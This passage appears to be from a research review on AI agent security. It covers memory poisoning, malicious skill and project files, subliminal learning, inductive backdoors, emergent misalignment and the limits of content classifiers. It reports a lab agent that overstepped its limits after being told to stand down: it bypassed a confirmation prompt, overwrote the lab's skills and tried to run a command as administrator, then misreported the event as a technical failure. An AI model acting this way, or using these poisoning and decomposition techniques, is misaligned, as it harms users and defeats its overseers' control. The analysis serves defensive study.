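Training does teach the model a boundary, but only for the cues it covers. The model can learn to ignore one bad cue without learning to rely on the right one. That experiment involved one model and a simple question. Broader training against an attacker that keeps changing its methods, like the training Guo and colleagues used, may leave fewer gaps.

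Changing the model's design might help more. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares ways of attaching a privilege level to text, including adding a signal to every token and supplying the signal again at the model's intermediate layers. Edelman and colleagues say that several related designs improved resistance to injection, but that the developers of those designs did not test them against imitated markers.

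Another option is to accept that the model will make mistakes and look for them. The software that runs a model always has a record of which channel each piece of text came through. Edelman and colleagues compare this record with the role that a probe infers from the model's activations, and raise an alarm if tool output registers as user text. They trained their probe on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks. At false-alarm rates below 1%, it caught more impersonations than probes trained on examples of injections.

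This is a check on the model's judgement, unlike safeguards that separate instructions from data outside the model. It works only against attacks that involve impersonation, so it would probably miss the sixth algebra problem, which got onto the answer sheet without any claim that it came from the user.

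## Text that gains authority when it is stored

A record of the channel a text came through helps only while it stays attached to the text. Agents often rewrite what they read, save the new version and use it weeks later, and the rewriting may remove the record.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its email and pay its invoices. In March, a supplier's email says that the supplier's account number has changed to X.

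1. The agent reads the email while summarising the week's messages. The harness marks the email as tool output.
2. The agent writes in its summary that the supplier has changed its account number to X.
3. When the session ends, the memory system picks out facts that look useful and saves "the account number is X".
4. In June, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The memory system retrieves the note, and the agent sends the money to X.

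The email showed only that someone had made a claim, but by June the note reads like a fact the company has confirmed. A careful bookkeeper who saw the email would phone the supplier, because fake changes of account details are a common fraud, but the note gives the agent no reason to check. A content classifier would not help, because "the account number is X" is harmless to read and may well be true.

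*MemoryDojo* (2026) models this process as two operations. After session t, the system updates its memory to Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the tools returned. Before the next session, it retrieves the stored content that seems relevant to the new task. An attacker who cannot edit the memory directly can still influence it through τₜ, and U need not preserve any link between a claim and its source.

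### Who writes stored text

| Stored text | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The agent or its memory system, drawing on anything in earlier sessions | At the start of a session or when it seems relevant |
| Session summary | A model, drawing on the conversation so far | For the rest of the session, in place of the original |
| Skill file | Whoever publishes or edits the skill | The description at startup, the rest when the agent uses the skill |
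| Project instruction file | The user, the user's employer and people who can change the project's files | Usually at the start of every session |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | When choosing a tool |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the long-term memory of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude saves notes, such as the user's corrections and the project's deadlines. An index of the notes loads at the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and Claude opens individual notes when it needs them.

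Companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that asked assistants to remember a company or its website favourably. The companies were all real businesses and had put the prompts behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with the company's prompt already filled in, so the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Even a perfect record of the channel each piece of text came through would label it as user text. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but did not publish a success rate. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that material an assistant merely reads also led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save false memories about a user.

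Session summaries come from *compaction*. When a conversation grows long, the agent pauses while a model writes a summary to replace it, as *Slipstream* (2026) explains. A summary can give an outsider's claim too much authority, as long-term memory can, but it can also drop the user's restrictions. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries and was told to keep safety rules, 53% of the rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover its goal by rereading its files, but not a rule that the user gave only in conversation.

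*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested how summarizing an agent's context affects whether it stays within its limits. Agents never overstepped their limits when they had the full context or a summary that included the limits, but 87% of runs ended in a violation when the summary omitted them. That is not a typical rate, because the tests used four areas that tended to produce violations. The comparison does show that the violations were caused by the missing limits and not by the shorter context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a separate step that copies out the user's constraints can preserve most of them.

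Skills are packages of instructions that people share on marketplaces. Some fetch material from the web, so they can change after a user has checked them (*Authoring Agent Skills*, 2026). A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use, but Li et al. (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Claude Code applies this list and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Reading a skill may not be enough to tell whether it is safe. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through skill files, includes 41 planted instructions that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the context.

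Project instruction files tell a coding agent how to work on a particular codebase. Claude Code uses one called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents use AGENTS.md. The project's copy is a shared file, so a contributor may be able to change it. Because Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message, a contributor's words can reach the model tagged as the user's.

The effect of a malicious memory file is uncertain. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested such files on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, with 36 programming tasks. The share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, or from about three fewer secure tasks to two more, with no consistent pattern. Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, so a developer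 who read just the final message would seldom learn that the file had influenced the code.

Agents use tool descriptions to decide which tool suits a task. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that one platform hosts more than 20,000 tools, and that attackers can reword a malicious description to get past filters. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires programs to treat annotations describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but someone still has to decide which servers to trust.

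### The authority-collapse benchmark

A summary discards information, so two different histories can produce the same summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a model with only the summary cannot tell which history produced it. If the user had typed the supplier's new account number, the saved note might have been identical to the one based on the email.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *authority collapse*, in which the memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the agent may use it. The paper's benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, measures it with pairs of histories based on 50 customer service conversations. In each pair, the user states a claim in one history (H⁺), while in the other (H⁻) the same claim comes only from the assistant or an outside source and the user never adopts it. A later request requires a value found only in that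 claim. Acting on the value is correct after H⁺ and prohibited after H⁻.

The benchmark covers seven ways a claim can gain authority, such as a third party's report becoming a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion becoming the user's decision. With 50 conversations, this gives 350 pairs.

Each claim has one of three labels:

- *Authorised* claims can support facts about the user, preferences, decisions and instructions.
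- *Attested* claims come from a trusted source but do not show what the user wants. A calendar can attest that Tuesday at ten is free, for example, but not that the user wants to book it.
- *Unendorsed* claims can serve as background, but the agent needs the user's approval before it takes a protected action based on them.

A memory has been wrongly upgraded when it implies a use that its label does not permit. The benchmark assigns labels by source alone, marking what the user says as authorised, what the assistant says as attested, and tool output as unendorsed. A real system would need a finer rule, because a company's own calendar and a stranger's email both arrive as tool output.

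Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model wrongly upgraded at least one unauthorised claim. In the other, it saved none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so it had nothing to upgrade.

The first three columns of results below cover memory writing and show averages over the seven sets of instructions. For the last two columns, the researchers gave each model a saved claim with no mention of its source, then made the later request.

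| Model | Unauthorised claims saved | Claims wrongly upgraded | Upgraded share of those saved | Prohibited action, no label | Prohibited action, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 46% | 54.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% | 56.3% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% | 52.0% | 1.1% |
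| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% | 46.6% | 1.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% | 52.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 69% | 38.6% | 1.7% |

The two GPT models upgraded the fewest claims, largely because they saved few. They still upgraded nearly half of the unauthorised claims they saved.

When Zhan and colleagues made the models save the claims, the models upgraded 55.8% of the unauthorised ones. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim, along with any uncertainty or endorsement, cut this to 9.9%, with almost as many claims saved. They conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, but that seems doubtful because the added instruction prevented more than four-fifths of the upgrades.

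Without a source or label, the models took the action 50.3% of the time on average when it was prohibited and 49.4% of the time when it was authorised. These rates had to be close, because the models received essentially the same text in both cases. More surprisingly, describing the source in the note itself lowered the prohibited rate only to 40.5%. A note that said "a supplier's email says the account number changed to X" might therefore not have protected the company. Storing the correct label as separate metadata lowered the rate to 5.8%, although GPT-5.4 mini often ignored the label.

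Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system, in which one model saved memories and acted on them while another labelled them. Without labels, the system took 59 prohibited actions in 350 cases. With labels, it took none and completed 140 authorised tasks, compared with 139 without them. That was still only 40% of the authorised tasks, partly because labels cannot restore claims that the system failed to save.

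The benchmark assumes that attackers cannot make their text look like the user's. The website buttons that Microsoft found make a company's text look like the user's, so the benchmark's rule would count that text as authorised.

### An agent that acted after reading a forwarded thread

An agent can also give too much weight to ordinary material that nobody wrote to influence it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a possible case in a University of Cincinnati laboratory. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run commands on its computer without review. It recommended installing a developer tool, but a second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the lab's work, objected. The lead researcher agreed to wait, and the second agent told the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the message.

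Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The thread was meant for human developers and contained no planted instruction. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem with the lab's setup. When the researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", the agent took this as approval and started the installation in its next message.

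Whenever a step failed, the agent tried something more drastic. It bypassed a confirmation prompt, installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17. It then installed a system-wide package and tried to run a command as administrator, which the computer blocked. The researcher stopped it about 12 minutes after the conversation began.

The order to stand down was only a message, so the agent could weigh it against everything else it had read, including a standing instruction to be resourceful. Cuadros and Maiga argue that software should enforce such refusals. Anthropic gives similar advice about Claude Code, which treats instruction files and memories as context that Claude may fail to follow. To block an action reliably, users need a hook, which is a command that runs regardless of what Claude decides.

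One case cannot establish how often this happens, whether other models would behave the same way, or whether the thread caused the behaviour. The agent had already recommended the tool, its instructions conflicted, and the lab had no policy on installing software, so the agent might have gone ahead after any ambiguous reply. The agent's explanation is weak evidence because it changed. The agent reported the event to the second agent, unprompted, as a technical failure, but when questioned later, it described something closer to a breach of policy. Cuadros also built and ran the system, although logs support the sequence of events. Researchers would need to repeat the situation many times, with and without the thread, to find out whether it mattered. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge these limits and offer "ambient persuasion" only as a provisional name.

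### Why deleting the original may not be enough

The lab's first clean-up was incomplete. The second agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but the 107 skills and the damaged registry were not found until a more thorough search days after the incident.

Stored text can be just as hard to remove. Suppose the company learns in July that the supplier's email was fake and deletes it. The note "the account number is X" is still in memory, and the agent may also have copied X into a list of suppliers, a summary of the spring's payments and a saved procedure for paying invoices. Some systems routinely delete the original. Claude Code, for example, removes old transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files, so a note can outlast the conversation that would explain it.

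*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai et al., 2026) tested six memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. In a smaller test, *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) had a system turn records of past tasks, some of them malicious, into skills. The skills triggered a violation on 10 of 25 tasks before the researchers deleted the malicious records and on 8 of 25 afterwards. That test used only one model and relied on automated checks instead of measuring real harm.

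Inspecting the memory may not reveal the problem. Users of Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot can read and delete saved notes, but a false account number looks like a real one. Claude Code can record when it last wrote a note and what kind of note it is, but neither detail shows who made the claim. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that errors in a session summary cannot be detected from the text alone.

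To roll back the damage, a system must have recorded each item's sources when it created the item. It can then trace everything derived from the fake email. Zhao and colleagues' method withdraws all of those items before repairing any, so that the agent cannot use a bad note in the meantime. It rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and restores only the versions that pass its checks. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) adds a search for independent support, so the note could stay if, for instance, the supplier had also confirmed X by phone.

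When records are complete, Zhao and colleagues' method leaves no affected item available, by design. But when they dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, presumably because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. Rollback also loses useful material. After deletions, the method restored only 22.4% of the items it considered for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

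It is also harder to show that a repair worked than that an attack did. Chen and colleagues note that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a repair has to cover every place where the influence might reappear. They found little research that tests whether repairs do this. Repairing the memory also does not reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere. If the agent paid X in June, the company has to try to recover the money through its bank.

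## Training data whose effect depends on source and framing

Someone can find and delete a bad note in an agent's memory, but the influence of training text spreads through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can simply delete it. Developers therefore try to remove harmful examples before training. But a model can pick up harmful behaviour from examples that look harmless, and what it learns from harmful examples depends partly on how the developer presents them.

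### Traits carried by number sequences

Suppose a developer tells a language model that it loves wolves, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The developer discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and further trains ("fine-tunes") a fresh copy of the model on the rest. This data never mentions wolves, yet the copy may name the wolf as its favourite animal much more often than before.

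Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. A teacher model writes the data, and a student model trains on them. They studied animal preferences and misalignment, which here means a general tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Their data included numbers, computer code and written reasoning. Their format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

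Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher model generated 30,000 number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 that had passed the filter. Control students trained on sequences from the same model without the preference. Among Qwen2.5-7B students asked about politicians, the control named Donald Trump about 0.06% of the time, while the student of a teacher that preferred him named him about 78% of the time.

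Other results were weaker. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the corresponding numbers. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from the control's. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, so a filter that judges each sequence separately would have almost no signal to use. A tiny difference could still add up over 10,000 sequences, so comparing the whole dataset with a clean one might show that the two differ, but not what a student would learn from the data. Knowing which model wrote the numbers would be a better warning than inspecting them.

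#### Why a shared starting point matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. In a simple version, the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output changes with each parameter.

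One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or does not move at all, whatever the inputs are about.

A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, the argument covers only small changes and does not determine how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also applies only loosely to experiments in which a system prompt gives the teacher its preference, because a prompt doesn't change any parameters.

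Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, to test whether the shared start is necessary. They varied the starting parameters and the order of the original training data, then counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
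|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even 19% is far more than chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared base model. But it is typically very small without one, and a developer who trains a model on output from another company's model probably faces less risk from this mechanism than one who trains a model on output from another model with the same base.

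It is less clear what carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on other models in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

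#### Limits and defences

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. "Artifact" is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all of Pythia's parameters. But the effect is fragile. One student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A developer who tested the student only without the prompt would miss most of the change.

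Cleaning the data is not a reliable remedy. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a modified form of the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting the data with clean examples could even strengthen the effect. In that study, a teacher model gave misaligned answers only to users called Michael. Students trained on mixtures of its number sequences for Michael and clean sequences became misaligned for Michael and almost never for anyone else. A general safety test that never used the name would probably have missed the misalignment.

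Inspecting the student can reveal some traits. An audit in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) looked for words that had become unusually likely. It detected single-word preferences with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but could not detect a broader change in behaviour. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method that identifies and blocks a trait without knowing it in advance, but tests the method on only one model and assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks.

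### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

The hospital manager identified an anonymous source by comparing three lists. A model in training can similarly connect biographical facts and then imitate the person they describe.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. Each fact was harmless, and no single fact identified him. Together, the facts led models to answer as Hitler and to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and 90 facts in *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation*. The model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% of the time after five.

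Putting the facts in the model's context window, without any training, also produced the effect. Llama 3.3 70B switched identity fairly abruptly at around six facts. As it took on the persona, its average alignment score (out of 100) fell from about 92 to 53 on the five main test questions and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

Berczi and colleagues explain the abrupt switch with Bayes' rule. Each fact multiplies the odds of the persona by P(fact | persona) / P(fact | ordinary assistant). Suppose the odds start at one in a million and each fact multiplies them by ten. Three facts raise them only to one in a thousand, but six make them even and nine make them a thousand to one. A filter that checks each fact separately can detect only that fact's factor of ten, not the combined effect.

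The explanation also fits some of the failures. Up to 90 in-context examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona, perhaps because the examples do not point to a character the model already knows well.

Betley and colleagues also studied *inductive backdoors*. A backdoor is a trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The training data for an ordinary backdoor pair the trigger with the unwanted response, so an inspector can look for the pair. In an inductive backdoor, the model instead infers the response from its general knowledge, such as the fact that the Terminator is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. In Berczi and colleagues' in-context version of a Terminator experiment, GPT-4.1's rate of evil responses levelled off at about 70% to 79% when the prompt gave the year as 1984, but stayed between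 about 2% and 8% when it gave 1995.

How deeply a model adopts such a persona is debatable. Berczi and colleagues think the in-context version is largely role-play, because models often work out that the user wants them to play a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a probe of Llama 3.3 70B's activations to estimate what the model treats as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of a historical figure's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, while fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Whether the model is playing a role may not matter to a user who receives harmful advice, but a shallow persona could be easier to remove.

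Attempts to remove a persona learned in fine-tuning have had mixed results. Berczi and colleagues showed their fine-tuned model examples of normal AI answers, which recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of training but only 14% after five. In another model, they had tied the Hitler persona to a formatting tag. Normal answers with the tag reduced how often the model identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, but the same kind of answers without the tag raised it to 72%.

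Another defence trains a model to answer a question the same way with and without facts about a persona in its context window. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B this way using facts about Hitler, then tested it on him and 43 other personas. Two of the four variants of the method stopped the model from adopting any of these personas, though one of the two also made its answers less aligned in benign cases. The defence protects against facts in the context window, but this result does not show that a developer can safely fine-tune on them.

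### Good advice in the wrong setting

Training examples can each give good advice in their own context and still teach a model to answer badly in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples from settings where choosing by sex is normal, such as livestock breeding, then asked them about fairness between men and women. Depending on the model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to share research data and code had a similar effect on answers about users' private data, where the misaligned share rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

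The habit had moved to a setting where it did not belong, as information does in the privacy violations Nissenbaum describes. The damage was also narrow. None of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2% on a standard test for broad misalignment, so a developer who ran only that test would have found little wrong.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write the training examples and test questions in matching pairs with similar wording, which probably made the effect larger than it would be with ordinary data. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original data four to one. Adding good examples from the affected subject did reliably help, but a developer has to know which subject is affected to do this.

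Political opinions can spread in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on defensible right- or left-leaning answers about economics, all of which passed moderation. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste.

### Harmful examples with an explanation

Framing also matters when the training examples are themselves harmful. Experiments with these examples show how much an item's role matters, although a content filter could in principle catch the examples.

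Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it express hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming. They call this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was weaker when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. One explanation is that an assistant seems malicious if it secretly gives users insecure code, but helpful if they requested the code for a class.

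In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method. The developer adds a system prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes the prompt when the model is deployed. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish. When every example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the resulting model usually answered in English but still often used capitals. The prompt already led the model to produce Spanish during training, so training did less to make it speak Spanish everywhere.

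A prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, but left the narrower behaviour in place. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention flawed code had no such effect in the insecure-code test, so the prompt's meaning matters. One of the three datasets contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it still became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

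Inoculation prompting can hide a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) applied it to the Hitler facts. One inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the model had no system prompt, but some other prompts brought the rate up to 13%. Restoring the inoculation prompt made the model identify as Hitler 90% of the time. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that most strongly restore suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt.

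Gautam and colleagues largely closed this gap by training inoculated models to answer the same way with and without the inoculation prompt. Misalignment with the prompt fell to near zero across three models, and misalignment without it stayed near zero. Prompts that paraphrased the original or invoked it indirectly also became less effective at eliciting misalignment.

### Demonstrations and quoted excerpts

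Most of these training experiments change the wording around an example as well as its role. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison that involved no training. The researchers put the same eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports into Gemini 3.1 Pro's context window, either as an assistant's replies to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 other questions.

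The rate of misaligned answers was higher with the demonstrations than with the excerpts, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Some of the questions involved money or physical risk, but the gap remained on 35 that did not. On those questions, the finance advice led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when presented as demonstrations and 1.1% when presented as excerpts.

The same question-and-answer pairs had no effect when a label described them as bad examples or someone else's case, so the formatting alone did not cause the difference. An explicit instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for the finance excerpts from 0% to 68.0%. That instruction had no effect with harmless excerpts, so the increase required both the harmful content and the instruction to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce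 this pattern.

The source of the advice affected some models' answers. Given an instruction to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the finance advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time when it appeared as tool output. Gemini responded about equally to both. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and excerpts.

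Two kinds of instruction to continue produced misaligned answers from Gemini 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. When a system message labelled the material as untrusted evidence, Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers among 105 for each combination of instruction and subject. They did not test attacks optimised to defeat the message.

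## What content classifiers catch and miss

Better training can correct a content classifier's misreadings, but it can't supply information the text doesn't contain. The hospital manager's request for a rota looks exactly like any other manager's, so the classifier has to treat them the same way.

### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose people send the same text x many times, and a fraction p of those cases are harmful. A filter that sees only x can pass them all, block them all or choose at random. If it blocks x with probability q, it wrongly passes a fraction (1 − q)p of the cases and wrongly blocks a fraction q(1 − p). Its total error rate is

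(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = p + q(1 − 2p).

As q rises from 0 to 1, the error rate changes in a straight line from p to 1 − p, so it can never fall below the smaller of the two. The derivation doesn't depend on how the filter works, so a larger model or more training data would not lower this minimum.

For example, suppose 1,000 people send x and 10 of them intend harm, so p is 1%. Passing everyone gives the lowest possible error rate, 1%, but misses all 10 harmful users. Blocking everyone misses none of them but stops 990 legitimate users. A third policy is to block only the users marked by a signal about the context. Suppose the signal marks 8 of the 10 harmful users and 20 of the 990 legitimate ones. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false block, then passing everyone does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks, blocking everyone as much as 990, and blocking only the marked users as much as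 220.

| Policy | Harmful users passed | Legitimate users blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everyone | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Block users the signal marks | 2 | 20 | 220 |

The signal cuts the total harm from errors by more than three-quarters, even though it results in 22 errors, compared with 10 from passing everyone. It is the least harmful option whenever a miss is between 2.5 and 485 times as harmful as a false block. A filter's error rate is therefore a poor guide to its value unless misses and false blocks are equally harmful.

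These numbers are invented, and the limit may hardly matter in ordinary traffic. The lowest possible error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all texts sent, and p is probably close to 0 or 1 for most of them. But attackers choose what they send, and if they copy requests that thousands of legitimate users also make, p stays low and the filter usually does best to let them through. That is how guard models could pass about 97% of DecompBench's split requests without obviously misreading them.

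### Classifiers without the owner's context

Zhang and Jiang state a similar limit for organisations that deploy agents. To recognise harm to such an organisation, a classifier may need to know which data and credentials the organisation owns, whom it trusts with them, and which actions it has authorised. They argue that a classifier without this information will miss some cases in which the harm depends on it, because an action can be harmful for one owner and harmless for another.

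The classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two owners, either by missing a leak or by blocking a legitimate email. The proposition is too strong if taken literally, because a classifier that blocks every email never misses a leak.

The proposition also does not establish how often this happens. Zhang and Jiang's own safety system, which combines fixed rules with a language model, caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm without a false alarm, but only 4 of AgentDojo's 27 planted tasks. Missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose language model they used as a judge also lacked the owner's context and caught 16 of the 27. Zhang and Jiang conclude that most of their system's shortfall came from rules they had written for the tools in AgentHarm, such as system commands, which did not carry over to tools for sending money or email.

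A classifier can often be right without the owner's context, because some actions are suspicious in most companies. But the same language model also flagged 28 of AgentHarm's 176 harmless scenarios, or 15.9%. Siu and colleagues could think of an ordinary reason for every planted task they examined, so a filter that always blocks those actions will sometimes block a user who has such a reason.

### How much harmless answers can reveal

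*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea behind mosaic prompts into a mathematical model. Most safety tests check whether a model produced a forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much an attacker learned, even if every output was acceptable.

Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

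p₁ log(p₁/p₀).

The ratio measures how much the attacker's confidence grew, and the p₁ in front gives more weight to attackers who end up fairly sure. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% scores about 2.0 with natural logarithms. One who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% has also become nine times as confident, but still knows very little and scores about 0.02.

To test this measure, the researchers used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that at least one of two guard models had flagged. Small attacking models broke each question into innocuous ones, put those to a larger model protected by several filters, and combined the answers. On average, this extracted more information than PAIR, a well-known automated jailbreak, and set off the filters less often. The experiment shows that information can get past filters, but because the questions are only stand-ins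 for dangerous knowledge, it doesn't show that anyone could cause serious harm with that information.

To work out how a provider could guarantee safety, Glukhov and colleagues then suppose that every answer, even to the worst question an attacker could choose, leaks at most ε on average. They prove that k answers in separate conversations leak at most kε in total, plus terms for how the answers depend on one another. If those terms are zero, a limit of 0.01 per answer guarantees only that 100 answers leak no more than 1 in total. A provider that wants a fixed overall limit has to make ε smaller as k grows, and an attacker with many accounts can hide how large k is.

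The same limit also restricts what legitimate users can learn. For any forbidden question, the information that a legitimate user gains from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

- ε, the permitted leakage
- how uncertain the user's own question would remain for someone who shared the attacker's knowledge of the forbidden topic
- how much the answer moves the attacker towards harmless beliefs

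A nurse and a would-be poisoner may both want to know the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous. Because they want the same fact, the provider can't tell the nurse much without also telling the poisoner. If the nurse asks about something unrelated to poisoning, the provider may be able to tell her much more without helping the poisoner.

These theorems give upper limits on leakage and usefulness, but they don't show how much a real filter leaks or how many legitimate users it will fail to help. To calculate those figures, a provider would need a complete list of forbidden answers and a description of what attackers already believe, which nobody has for open-ended questions. The trade-off also depends on the model treating everyone who asks the same question alike. A provider that could verify the nurse's identity might answer her but not the poisoner.

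### Content that is dangerous in itself

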